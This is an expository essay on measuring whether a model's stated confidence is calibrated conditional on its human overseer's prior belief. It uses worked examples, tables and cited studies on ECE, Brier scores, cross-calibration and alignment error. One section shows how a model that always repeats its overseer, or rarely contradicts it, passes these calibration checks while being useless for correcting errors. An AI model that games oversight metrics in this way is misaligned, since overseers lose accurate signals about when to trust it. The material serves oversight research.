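# Calibration of model confidence conditional on the human overseer's belief

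## Calibration and what an average can hide

A machine learning model's confidence is the probability it attaches to an answer. The model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. The overseer is the person, group or weaker model whose labels or judgments train, check or supervise the model, and the overseer's belief is the answer the overseer held before seeing the model's. Calibration conditional on that belief is stricter because confidence must match how often the model is right separately for each belief. A model can be calibrated overall but not for every belief, and it can be miscalibrated in the cases where it contradicts its overseer.

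*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), an early research agenda for the field, explains the ordinary standard of calibration with weather forecasts. If a calibrated model gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains on 70% of those occasions. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted models to be calibrated so that the people overseeing them would know when to trust them and when to override them. They warned that people who cannot tell may defer too much and cede too much control.

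Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, wrote the condition as an equation:

P(the chosen answer is right, given confidence p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

Confidence here is the probability the model assigns to its chosen answer being right, so a model that gives "yes" a 20% probability answers "no" with 80% confidence. Evaluators either read this number from the model's internal probabilities or ask the model to state it. Asking works even when a company keeps the internal probabilities private.

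### Diagram, calibration error, Brier score

No finite test can check the equation at every value of p, because few answers share exactly the same confidence. Evaluators therefore sort answers into bins of similar confidence. A reliability diagram plots the share of right answers in each bin against the bin's average confidence. A calibrated model's points fall on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

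In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, state that chance for each one, and then try to settle them. After the researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly posed, 87 remained, of which the model settled 9. Each success required a proof in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer checks, so the score did not depend on whether a reader found the argument convincing.

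| Stated confidence | Problems | Average confidence | Share solved | Gap | Problems × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 | 0.477 | 20.0 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 | 0.568 | 10.8 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 | 0.548 | 9.3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 | 0.450 | 3.6 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.900 | 0.9 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

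ECE = Σ (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |average confidence in bin − share right in bin|.

The last column adds up to 44.6, and dividing by 87 gives an ECE of 0.513. The model's stated chances were, on average, about 51 percentage points too high. Despite this poor calibration, they still carried some information about how to rank the problems. In about 71% of pairs of one solved and one failed problem, the solved problem had the higher stated chance.

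ECE discards the direction of the error, so *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) also reports the difference between average confidence and accuracy. Across eleven models, average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, so the models were overconfident by nine points. ECE also depends on where the bins begin and end. Suppose half the answers in a 60–70% bin have 62% confidence and are right 72% of the time, while the other half have 68% confidence and are right 58% of the time. The bin has 65% confidence and 65% accuracy, so its gap is zero. Splitting the bin at 65% gives two bins, each with a gap of ten points.

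The Brier score needs no bins. It is named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, whose *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) addressed the long-running dispute over how to grade forecasts. As now usually applied to model confidence, the score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), averaged over all cases. An answer at 80% confidence scores 0.04 if right and 0.64 if wrong. If 80 out of 100 such answers are right, the average is (80 × 0.04 + 20 × 0.64) ÷ 100 = 0.16.

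A lower Brier score is better. If the true chance of being right is q and the model states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The model controls only the first term, which is zero when p equals q, so it gets the best expected score by stating its true chance of being right. On the geometry conjectures the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that stating 50% on every problem would have given.

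The Brier score measures more than calibration. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard decomposition, in which the score equals the average squared calibration error plus the average variance of outcomes among cases with the same confidence. In the hundred-answer example, the calibration error is zero, so the whole 0.16 comes from the variance. A more accurate model can therefore have a better Brier score than another model even if it is worse calibrated.

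That complicates a result from *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions and concluded that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. The two models behind that conclusion, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, both had a Brier score of 0.103 to three decimals, so the comparison between them is weak evidence. Firmer evidence comes from the bottom of the ranking, where five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence each time.

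### When errors cancel

All these measures average over cases that may differ in kind. Detommaso and colleagues imagined a model that answers questions about US state capitals and supplies citations for theorems in functional analysis. It could be systematically underconfident about the capitals and overconfident about the citations, yet perfectly calibrated overall.

Michael and colleagues asked models to guess a person's age at death and to state the chance that the guess would land within a given number of years. When the guess had to land within one year, the models were overconfident, with an average confidence of 34.2% and an actual chance of 9.6%. When the margin was twenty years, they were underconfident, with an average confidence of 80.5% and an actual chance of 92.0%. One of the models, OpenAI's o3, looked almost perfectly calibrated on average, with a confidence of 54.1% and a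 score of 54.2%. But its overconfidence still rose with difficulty, by roughly nine points for a question whose best achievable score was fifty points lower.

Besides dividing the cases by difficulty, evaluators can divide them by what the overseer believed. The first practical obstacle is that they often have no record of the truth apart from the overseer's answers.

### Overseers and their labels

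Overseers in this sense include crowd workers who mark posts as sexist, physicists who write answer keys, and researchers who rank proposals. Their labels are often treated as the truth because nothing better is available. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can pick the stronger of two AI safety research proposals, and wrote that on the hardest tasks to verify "we have to use human judgment as ground truth". They had experts discuss their disagreements, and kept only the 92 pairs with a strongly held preference and a clear gap in scores. Even then, they estimated that other experts would agree with the labels 77% of the time.

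Dataset builders have also traditionally assumed that each item has one correct label and treated disagreement among annotators as noise to average away, according to *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026). *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that the labels stop changing once a benchmark comes out, and that later benchmarks copy them, including the errors.

When the overseer's label is treated as truth, a model is scored as wrong exactly when it contradicts the overseer. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) acknowledges that its accuracy figures measure agreement with the annotators. Reviewers checked 46 records on which GPT-4o or o3-mini had contradicted the annotators and found that a significant portion of the supposed model errors were annotator errors. They did not check the records on which the models and annotators all agreed,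 which could contain shared mistakes, so the models' true accuracy remained unknown.

For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had specialists re-examine questions from three benchmarks built on public material, choosing questions on which every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked incorrect. The specialists attributed 148 of the 152 cases (97%) to defective questions, wrong reference answers or graders that rejected correct work, and only four to errors by the model. Because the audit covered only apparent failures, the 97% is a rate among disagreements with the official marking, not the error rate of the benchmarks as a whole.

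Specialists could settle those physics questions by working them through. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, concerns tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed, so that human approval does not show that an answer is correct. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot reliably judge unaided. These methods include debate between models and splitting a hard task into parts that are easier to check. The overseer may be a person or, as *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) allows, some other weak evaluator.

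### A thousand questions

Now suppose we can check a model's answers against an independent source of truth. The model answers 1,000 yes/no questions, each at 80% confidence, and gets 800 right. All the answers fall in one bin, where average confidence equals accuracy, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence in each answer and gets 800 right, so its calibration is perfect on average. An overseer has already answered the same questions. The two agree on 700, of which the model gets 620 right (88.6%), and contradict each other on 300, of which the model gets 180 right (60%). The overseer is right on the same 620 and on the 120 contradictions that the model gets wrong, for a total of 740 (74%). The model is therefore more accurate than the overseer overall, but it is overconfident by 20 points when they contradict each other.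 The average hides this because the model is underconfident by 8.6 points on the larger group where they agree, which exactly offsets the overconfidence.

In the mirror case, the model is right on 285 of the 300 contradictions and 515 of the 700 agreements, so it still gets 800 right at 80% confidence. But its confidence is now 15 points too low where it contradicts the overseer, which is where it could correct the overseer's mistakes, and 6.4 points too high where the two agree. The overseer in this case is right 53% of the time, little better than chance.

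| | Agreements right (of 700) | Contradictions right (of 300) | Model's accuracy | Overseer's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident when contradicting | 620 (88.6%) | 180 (60%) | 80% | 74% |
| Underconfident when contradicting | 515 (73.6%) | 285 (95%) | 80% | 53% |
| Calibrated in both groups | 560 (80%) | 240 (80%) | 80% | 62% |

Accuracy, ECE and Brier score (0.16) are identical in all three rows, so readers cannot use these standard measures to tell the models apart. Using the overseer's labels as the truth would not help, because every model in the table would then score 70%, its rate of agreement with the overseer, and would look ten points overconfident.

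### What contradictions decide

The table's last two columns follow from a short piece of algebra. Let c be the share of questions on which model and overseer contradict each other, d the share of those contradictions that the model gets right, and a the share of agreements that are right. On a yes/no question, two parties who agree are both right or both wrong, and of two who contradict each other exactly one is right. Therefore

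model accuracy = (1 − c)a + cd

overseer accuracy = (1 − c)a + c(1 − d)

and subtracting the second line from the first leaves

model accuracy − overseer accuracy = c(2d − 1).

Cases where the model and the overseer agree don't affect the difference in their accuracy. The difference is 0.3 × (1.2 − 1), or 6 points, in the first row and 0.3 × (1.9 − 1), or 27 points, in the mirror case. A model is more accurate than its overseer only if it is right in more than half of their contradictions, and its lead can't exceed the rate at which the two contradict each other. With three or more possible answers, both can be wrong in a contradiction, as happened in a few of the argument-classification records. The difference then becomes c(d − e), where e is the share of contradictions the overseer gets right.

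The identity also converts a model's confidence into an implied accuracy lead over its overseer. For a model that contradicts its overseer on 30% of questions, at 80% confidence each time, the implied lead is 0.3 × (1.6 − 1), or 18 percentage points. The true lead is 6 points in one case and 27 in the other.

Contradictions matter most because they are the only cases in which following the model's answer changes the overseer's, although low confidence might still prompt a second look when the two agree. In a contradiction, the overseer has to choose between the two answers, and the model's confidence is a reason to choose one of them. If spoiling a correct answer does as much harm as repairing a wrong one does good, the overseer in the first example should switch every time, which repairs 180 answers and spoils 120, raising accuracy from 74% to 80%. If spoiling an answer does three times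 as much harm, switching is worthwhile only when the model is right in more than 75% of contradictions. An overseer who believes the stated 80% switches, for a gain of 180 and a loss of 360, counting each repair as 1. In the mirror case, the harm comes from not switching. If a spoiled answer does nine times as much harm as a repair does good, switching is worthwhile only above 90%, so an overseer who believes the stated 80% ignores the model and forgoes a gain of 285 that would have come with a loss of only 135.

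## Measuring calibration given the overseer's belief

On a yes/no question, let Y be the truth (1 for yes, 0 for no), p the probability the model gives to "yes", and H the overseer's belief. The model is conditionally calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | p, H) = p, for every combination of p and H that occurs.

When a conditionally calibrated model gives "yes" an 80% probability, "yes" is right 80% of the time on questions where the overseer believed "yes" and 80% of the time on questions where the overseer believed "no". Averaging over the overseer's belief H gives the ordinary condition, P(Y = 1 | p) = p, so a conditionally calibrated model is also calibrated overall. For questions with more than two answers, p is the confidence in the chosen answer, and Y = 1 means that answer is right.

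Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, define calibration relative to any way of sorting cases into groups. With the overseer's belief as the group, their definition shows what the conditional version adds to ordinary calibration:

P(Y = 1 | p, H) = P(Y = 1 | p).

Calibration given the overseer's belief requires that, once the model's probability is known, the overseer's belief adds no information about the truth. A model fails this requirement whenever the overseer has useful evidence that the model lacks, even if the model made the best possible use of its own evidence.

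### Choosing and recording the belief

An evaluator can record H, in increasing detail, as whether the overseer agrees with the model, as the overseer's answer, or as that answer with a confidence. A model that is calibrated given a finer record is also calibrated given a coarser one, because the coarse cells are averages of the fine ones, but the reverse need not hold. Suppose a model contradicts its overseer 300 times at 80% confidence and is right 240 times. It could still be right in 90% of the 150 cases where it answers "yes" against the overseer's "no", and in only 70% of the 150 where it answers "no" against a "yes". The evaluator would see these two ten-point errors only by recording the overseer's answers. Likewise, a model might be right in 95% of its contradictions of a hesitant "no" but in 65% of its contradictions of a firm one, and the evaluator would see this only by recording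 the overseer's confidence.

Recording confidence more finely leaves fewer cases in each cell, so researchers usually use only a few levels. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, sorted people's confidence into three levels holding roughly equal numbers of cases. They cited behavioural studies in which people's confidence took only a few distinct values.

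When several people judge the same question, the evaluator also has to decide whose belief to condition on. Suppose a model gives "yes" an 80% probability on 400 questions. A reviewer and the majority of a panel each believe either "yes" or "no", with 100 questions in each of the four combinations. The true answer is "yes" on every question where the majority believes "yes" and on 60% of those where it believes "no", whatever the reviewer believes. The model is then perfectly calibrated given the reviewer's belief, but 20 points overconfident when it contradicts the majority. Swapping the reviewer and the majority gives the opposite case, so neither kind of calibration implies the other. It makes sense to use the belief of whoever would act on the contradiction, which is the individual if one person checks each output and the majority if the training labels are majority votes.

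A majority answer also doesn't show how the panel's members arrived at it. *What a Calibrated Probability Hides* (2026) distinguishes disagreement among people who are each confident from uncertainty that everyone shares. Both can produce the same pooled probability, but disagreement calls for finding out whose perspective applies, while shared uncertainty calls for more evidence. An evaluator who keeps only the majority's answer can't tell whether a model contradicted a divided panel or one whose members were all unsure.

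Calibration given the overseer's belief also differs from matching that belief. *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024), a method for subjective tasks, compares a model's confidence with the distribution of opinion in a crowd and has the model abstain when the two are far apart. If 70% of the crowd believes "no", a model matches the crowd by giving "yes" a probability of about 30%. A conditionally calibrated model could give "yes" 90% on the same question if "yes" is right in 90% of such cases. Matching the crowd makes sense when there is no truth apart from opinion, but it cannot show whether a model is right to disagree with the crowd.

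Whichever belief the evaluator chooses, the overseer must state it before seeing the model's answer. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez build this into their definition of H. They analysed 15,063 predictions by 471 people who stated their confidence before and after seeing a classifier's confidence. The higher the classifier's confidence in an answer, the further people moved towards it, whatever they had believed at the start, so a belief recorded afterwards partly reflects the model's influence. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) offers a simple way to monitor this influence by calculating, at each stage of an experiment, the difference between the AI's average confidence (80.4%) and the participants' average confidence in themselves.

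Recording the overseer's belief too late can completely hide miscalibration. In the thousand-question example, one model gave 80% confidence on every question and was right on 620 of the 700 where it agreed with the overseer and 180 of the 300 where it contradicted them. If the overseer adopts the model's answer in every contradiction and the evaluator records the belief only then, the data contain 1,000 agreements, of which 800 are right. The model looks conditionally calibrated, even though it was overconfident by 20 points on the contradictions.

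Careless recording does the same harm to a lesser degree. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) warn in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* that noisy reports of people's confidence can distort such checks. If one in ten of the overseer's answers in the example is misrecorded at random, 30 contradictions turn into agreements and 70 agreements into contradictions. There are then 340 apparent contradictions, and the model is right on 224 of them, or 66%. The measured overconfidence falls from 20 points to 14.

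### Gaps within cells

A cell is the set of cases that share a range of model confidence and a value of the overseer's belief. The basic measurement is the signed gap in each cell:

signed gap = share right − average confidence.

A positive gap means underconfidence and a negative gap means overconfidence. Two summaries follow from it:

conditional ECE = Σ (cases in cell ÷ all cases) × |signed gap|

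worst-cell gap = the largest |signed gap| in any cell.

For the model above, with H recorded as agreement or contradiction, the calculation is:

| Cell | Cases | Share right | Average confidence | Signed gap | Contribution to conditional ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements | 700 | 88.6% | 80% | +8.6 points | 0.06 |
| Contradictions | 300 | 60.0% | 80% | −20 points | 0.06 |

The conditional ECE is 0.12 and the worst-cell gap is 0.20, although the overall ECE is 0. The overall calculation adds the signed gaps before taking the absolute value, so +0.06 and −0.06 cancel. The conditional calculation takes the absolute values before adding, so the conditional ECE can never be lower than the overall ECE computed with the same confidence bins. The mirror-image model has a conditional ECE of 0.09 and a worst-cell gap of 0.15.

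Squaring the gaps instead of taking their absolute values connects the result to the Brier score. The weighted average of the squared gaps in the table is 0.017. The model's Brier score would fall by that amount, from 0.160 to 0.143, if it stated 88.6% confidence on agreements and 60% on contradictions.

Conditional ECE gives rare cells little weight. If a model contradicts its overseer on 1% of questions and is overconfident by 50 points on each, those questions add only 0.005 to the total. The worst-cell gap detects this overconfidence, but it is also sensitive to noise. Suppose the example had a third cell of five cases, where the model was 80% confident and got two right. The gap there would be 40 points, twice the gap on the 300 contradictions, and could easily be due to chance.

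*Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) deals with this by scaling each group's calibration error by its expected sampling noise before taking the maximum:

M = max over groups k of (error in k) × (noise in the whole sample ÷ noise in k).

When every case has the same confidence and the same weight, the noise ratio is the square root of the group's share of all cases. Multiplying each gap by this ratio turns the 40-point gap on five cases into 0.03 and the 20-point gap on 300 contradictions into 0.11, so the contradictions have the larger scaled gap. But a low scaled value can mean either that a group is well calibrated or that it has too few cases to tell, and contradictions may well be the smallest group. Evaluators should therefore report the signed gap and the number of cases for every cell next to any summary.

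### The cross-calibration test

Economists also arrived at conditional calibration, while looking for a way to expose false experts. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra had shown that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass an ordinary calibration test by randomizing forecasts in the right way. In *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, Feinberg and Stewart (2008) found that this strategy fails when the tester has a second forecaster to compare.

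The cross-calibration test divides the range of probabilities from 0 to 1 into at least five equal intervals. In each period, every forecaster names the interval they believe contains the probability of an event, without seeing the others' choices for that period. The tester then groups the periods by their combination of forecasts and computes how often the event happened in each group. A forecaster passes if, for every combination that keeps recurring, the event's long-run frequency lies within the interval that forecaster named.

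Feinberg and Stewart illustrate the test with unemployment. Suppose one forecaster repeatedly puts the chance of a rise at 40% while another puts it at 30%. Unemployment cannot rise both 40% and 30% of the time in the periods with that pair of forecasts, so with narrow enough intervals at least one forecaster must fail. Each could have passed if tested alone, because its errors in these periods could cancel out its errors in others. They proved that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities passes with probability one, whatever the others do. When such a forecaster is present, a false expert fails for all but a topologically small set of possible true processes.

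In oversight, the model is one forecaster and the overseer is the other. The model passes the test if, for each pair of forecasts, the observed frequency falls within the model's forecast interval. The overseer doesn't need to pass. Wider intervals make the test less precise. With five intervals, for example, a model that forecasts 60–80% passes if the observed frequency is anywhere in that range.

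Strähl and Ziegel (2015), in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, extended the idea to forecasts of quantities such as inflation. For yes/no outcomes they proved that cross-calibration is equivalent to

P(Y = 1 | p₁, p₂, …, pₖ) = p₁,

where p₁ is the forecast under test and the others are competing forecasts. With one competitor, the overseer, this is conditional calibration with H recorded as a probability. They also proved that a forecaster who is cross-calibrated against a group is cross-calibrated against any part of it. Calibration given the full set of a panel's beliefs therefore guarantees calibration given each member's belief. It also covers the majority's, which is a function of the members' beliefs.

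In one of Strähl and Ziegel's examples, two forecasters predict a quantity whose spread varies from case to case. The first knows the exact spread, while the second knows only how likely each spread is. Both make ideal use of what they know, but only the first is cross-calibrated against the other. Strähl and Ziegel also found the original test hard to use on real data, since some pairs of forecasts are so rare that an ideal forecaster passed in only 11% of simulated runs of 10,000 periods.

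Overseer and model may also exchange views several times. For that setting, *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) defines conversation calibration, which requires a party's predictions in every round to be calibrated given what the other party predicted in the previous round. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) uses the same condition but groups the other party's predictions into ranges. The order of events still matters, because each prediction comes after the belief that defines its cell. For predictions with several components, *Tractable Agreement Protocols* requires each component to be calibrated given only the other party's prediction of that component, because conditioning on all the components at once would create an unmanageable number of cells.

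### Alignment errors

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez ask for something weaker than a match between probability and frequency. In their 2023 framework, a model's confidence is aligned with a person's if the truth of "yes" never becomes less likely as both confidences in "yes" rise. Formally, for any two cells (h, p) and (h′, p′) with h ≤ h′ and p ≤ p′,

P(Y = 1 | h, p) ≤ P(Y = 1 | h′, p′).

The motive is practical. A sensible person gives more weight to "yes" when both they and the model are more confident in it, and that habit can mislead them if the truth runs the other way. Two numbers measure how badly a model breaks the rule. Write [x]₊ for x when it is positive and 0 otherwise. Then

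expected alignment error (EAE) = (1/N) Σ [P(Y = 1 | h, p) − P(Y = 1 | h′, p′)]₊

maximum alignment error (MAE) = the largest of those differences,

where the sum runs over all N pairs of cells with h ≤ h′ and p ≤ p′, including each cell paired with itself.

To compute them for the thousand-question example, suppose that the models do equally well whether they answer "yes" or "no". The share of questions whose true answer is "yes" is then:

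| Model's probability of "yes" | Overseer's belief | Model overconfident when contradicting | Model underconfident when contradicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | no | 11.4% | 26.4% |
| 20% | yes | 40.0% | 5.0% |
| 80% | no | 60.0% | 95.0% |
| 80% | yes | 88.6% | 73.6% |

For the overconfident model, "yes" becomes more likely whenever the model's or the overseer's confidence in it rises, so both alignment errors are 0 even though the conditional ECE is 0.12. For the underconfident model, "yes" is less likely to be right when the overseer believed it. When that model gives "yes" 80%, "yes" is right 95% of the time if the overseer believed "no" but only 73.6% if the overseer believed "yes". The MAE is the difference between these rates, 0.214. A violation of the same size occurs at 20%, and there are nine pairs of cells, so the EAE is (0.214 + 0.214) ÷ 9 = 0.048.

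Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez divide by the number of pairs when computing the EAE, but in their 2026 paper Corvelo Benz and colleagues divide by the number of cells. Dividing by cells would give 0.107 for the same model, so readers cannot compare EAE values across papers without checking each paper's formula.

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) shows how a model can be calibrated on average but miscalibrated given a person's belief. Participants guessed the colour of a card drawn from a pile of 65. Each saw 21 of the cards and stated a confidence that the drawn card was red before seeing the AI's confidence. At each level of AI confidence, half the piles had more red cards than that confidence implied and half had correspondingly fewer, so the AI was perfectly calibrated on average. For one group, the researchers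 biased the 21 visible cards so that they tended to include too few reds when the pile had more than the AI's confidence implied, and too many when it had fewer. In that group, when participants had low confidence in red, the pile therefore tended to hold more red cards than the AI's confidence implied.

That group had an MAE of 0.20, compared with 0.06 in a group that saw unbiased samples. Yet its measured ECE was lower, at 0.036 against 0.055, so choosing between the two by ECE would have favored the one with worse alignment. The unbiased group also shows that alignment error can be small without conditional calibration. A participant in that group who saw more red cards had good reason to expect more red cards in the pile than the AI's figure implied, so the AI could not be conditionally calibrated.

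The four tasks in the 2023 data show a similar split, though nobody created it deliberately. The classifier's ECE was 0.084 on a task about dating paintings and 0.109 on a task about guessing incomes from census data. But the MAE was 0.058 on the painting task and 0.298 on the income task, and the EAE was 20 times as high on the income task.

### Which conditions imply which

Conditional calibration implies perfect alignment. If P(Y = 1 | p, H) = p in every cell, the chance of "yes" rises with p and does not change with H. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved an approximate version using multicalibration, which means calibration on every group in a chosen collection. If the calibration error for each value of the overseer's belief is at most α/2, no alignment violation exceeds α, except in a small share of cases that their definition exempts. This is because errors in two correctly ordered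 cells can put them out of order by at most the sum of the errors. For example, errors of up to five points in each cell allow a violation of at most ten points. The next table gives a counterexample for each implication that fails.

| What holds | What can still fail | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Overall calibration | Alignment | The underconfident model: overall ECE 0, MAE 0.214 |
| Overall calibration and alignment together | Conditional calibration | The overconfident model: overall ECE 0, MAE 0, conditional ECE 0.12 |
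| Alignment | Overall calibration | A conditionally calibrated model that starts to state 99% wherever it used to state 80%: the order of its cells stays the same, but it is 19 points overconfident there |

Corvelo Benz and colleagues also use a weaker form of alignment, which requires only that, for each human belief, "yes" is more likely to be correct when the model gives it a higher probability. The underconfident model meets this requirement too. When its probability of "yes" goes from 20% to 80%, the share of cases where "yes" is correct rises from 26.4% to 95% if the overseer believed "no", and from 5% to 73.6% if the overseer believed "yes".

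Alignment error is therefore a poor substitute for conditional ECE in checking whether a model is overconfident when it contradicts the overseer. In the example, alignment error is zero for the model with that fault and positive for the model with the opposite fault. It is useful instead for detecting cases where the overseer's confidence and the truth move in opposite directions.

### Selecting cases by the outcome

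An evaluator who worries about mistaken overseers can't measure calibration using only the cases in which the overseer was wrong, because whether the overseer was wrong depends on the truth that the model was trying to predict. On yes/no questions, the model's accuracy in these cases is 100% where it contradicted the overseer and 0% where it agreed, however good the model is. Any honest probability between 0% and 100% will therefore appear miscalibrated.

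Pooling the two groups does not help. Take the model from the thousand-question example that is calibrated at 80% confidence in both cells, with 560 of 700 agreements and 240 of 300 contradictions right. The overseer is wrong on the 140 agreements that the model gets wrong and on the 240 contradictions that it gets right. The model is right in 63% of those 380 cases, which looks like 17 points of overconfidence, and in 90% of the other 620, which looks like 10 points of underconfidence. An evaluator could easily mistake this calibrated model for one that is overconfident whenever its overseer errs.

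In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) describe how the public judges forecasts mostly after a disaster, which makes constantly predicting disaster a winning strategy. They simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared a forecaster who used all the available information with an "extremist" who added 2.5 to each of that forecaster's predictions. Over all outcomes, the informed forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. On roughly the highest 5% of outcomes, however, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 compared with 2.12. A score that counted only the cases where the overseer was wrong would similarly reward a model for contradicting every one of the overseer's answers with complete confidence.

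*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that separating forecasts by outcome is enough to bias the evaluation, even when the forecasts are calibrated. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) names two studies, one from 2024 and one from 2026, that still scored forecasts only where an extreme event had occurred.

Conditioning on the outcome can measure something other than calibration. *GRACE* (2025), a benchmark built around a quiz tournament, distinguishes the chance that a team's guess is right given that it buzzes from the chance that it buzzes given that its guess is right. Only the first concerns calibration. The second shows how readily confidence responds to being right, and a forecaster can score perfectly on it while stating the wrong probabilities. For example, a model that gives 60% to every right answer and 55% to every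 wrong one separates them perfectly, but it is badly calibrated because its answers are always right at 60% and always wrong at 55%.

Lerch and colleagues' remedy is to sort cases by the forecast instead of the outcome. In oversight, the evaluator can sort by anything fixed before the outcome is known, including the model's confidence and the overseer's belief. To find cases where the overseer is likely to be wrong, the evaluator can select those where the overseer was unsure, or topics on which the overseer's earlier record was poor. A calibrated model can still fail on these cases if the selection uses evidence the model lacks, but the selection no longer guarantees that it will fail.

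With three or more possible answers, this problem is less severe but remains, because a model that agrees with a mistaken overseer is still always wrong.

### Passing without contradicting

A model can avoid miscalibrated contradictions by never contradicting its overseer. Suppose an overseer is right 74% of the time, both when answering "yes" and when answering "no", and a model always repeats the overseer's answer with 74% confidence. The model satisfies P(Y = 1 | p, H) = p in every cell that occurs, so its conditional ECE and both alignment errors are zero, even though it can never correct the overseer's mistakes.

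The cross-calibration test has the same gap because it checks only combinations of forecasts that recur infinitely often. *On comparison of expert* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2017) constructs two forecasters who are always certain. They contradict each other on the first day and agree on every later day. One is right every day, so the other is wrong only on the first. Both pass the test because the only combination of forecasts that could distinguish them occurs once.

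Real evaluations can lose contradictions less obviously, through filtering or abstention. In their 2023 analysis, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez left out cells with fewer than 30 cases to keep their estimates reliable. That is reasonable for estimating an average, but if a model rarely contradicts a confident overseer, the rule removes those contradictions. Abstention can have the same effect. A model that follows *Crowd-Calibrator* abstains when its confidence is far from the crowd's opinion, so few strong contradictions are left to test.

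A claim of calibration in contradictions therefore needs to report the contradiction rate c, the model's accuracy in contradictions d, and its mean confidence in them m. On yes/no questions, the model's accuracy exceeds the overseer's by c(2d − 1). The model's confidence implies a lead of c(2m − 1), which exceeds the true lead by 2c(m − d).

| Model | Contradiction rate | Accuracy in contradictions | Mean confidence in contradictions | True lead | Implied lead |
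|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident when contradicting | 30% | 60% | 80% | 6 points | 18 points |
| Underconfident when contradicting | 30% | 95% | 80% | 27 points | 18 points |
| Calibrated, contradicts often | 30% | 80% | 80% | 18 points | 18 points |
| Calibrated, contradicts rarely | 1% | 80% | 80% | 0.6 points | 0.6 points |
| Calibrated, contradicts at random | 30% | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 0 points |
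| Repeats the overseer | 0% | undefined | undefined | 0 points | 0 points |

The model that often contradicts the overseer and the model that rarely does differ only in the first number, so reporting calibration alone would make them look equally useful. A small gap between accuracy and confidence is not enough either, because the model that contradicts at random also has a small gap, yet its contradictions are worthless to the overseer. If a model never contradicts the overseer, the evaluator should report its accuracy in contradictions as undefined, since a gap of zero would look like success.

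Opposite errors at high and low confidence can cancel out and make d equal m, so the evaluator should also report the signed gap in contradictions for each confidence range.

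## Finding the truth when the overseer may be wrong

Measuring how often a model is right when it contradicts the overseer requires a source of truth other than the overseer. Scoring against the overseer's own labels makes every contradiction count as wrong and every agreement as right. Regardless of its real accuracy, a model that always states 80% confidence would then look 80 points overconfident when it contradicts the overseer and 20 points underconfident when it agrees.

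Labels from a second person help only to the extent that this person's mistakes differ from the overseer's. Take the model from the thousand-question example that is calibrated in both cells. Its overseer is wrong on 140 of the 700 agreements and 240 of the 300 contradictions. Suppose a second labeller repeats a third of the overseer's mistakes and makes no others. Then 80 of the model's 240 correct contradictions are marked wrong, so its measured accuracy in contradictions falls from 80% to 53%. In agreements, it rises to 87%. If the same number of labelling errors (about 127) fell at random, both figures would be 72%. The shared mistakes therefore make this calibrated model look 27 points overconfident when it contradicts its overseer, compared with eight points in both cells if the errors were random.

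### Checkable tasks

For some tasks the truth does not depend on anyone's opinion. Software can test a program or check a proof, for example. Such checks establish whether an answer meets a specification, but people write the specification and the grading software, and can get either wrong. The physics audit by Ansari and colleagues covered six benchmarks whose questions all have definite final answers. Its specialists attributed 194 of the 308 errors they classified to defective questions or reference answers, 95 to graders and 19 to the model. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as √6P/18, which is the same quantity. One question asked for an energy without specifying a convention that changes the result by a factor of four.

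On two of the benchmarks, the specialists checked every question in their sample, not just those the model had apparently failed. They found defects in 30 of 50 questions on condensed matter theory and 21 of 56 research-level questions from the CritPt benchmark. A published answer key is therefore a belief that may be wrong, so evaluators should have specialists work through a random sample of the questions before relying on it.

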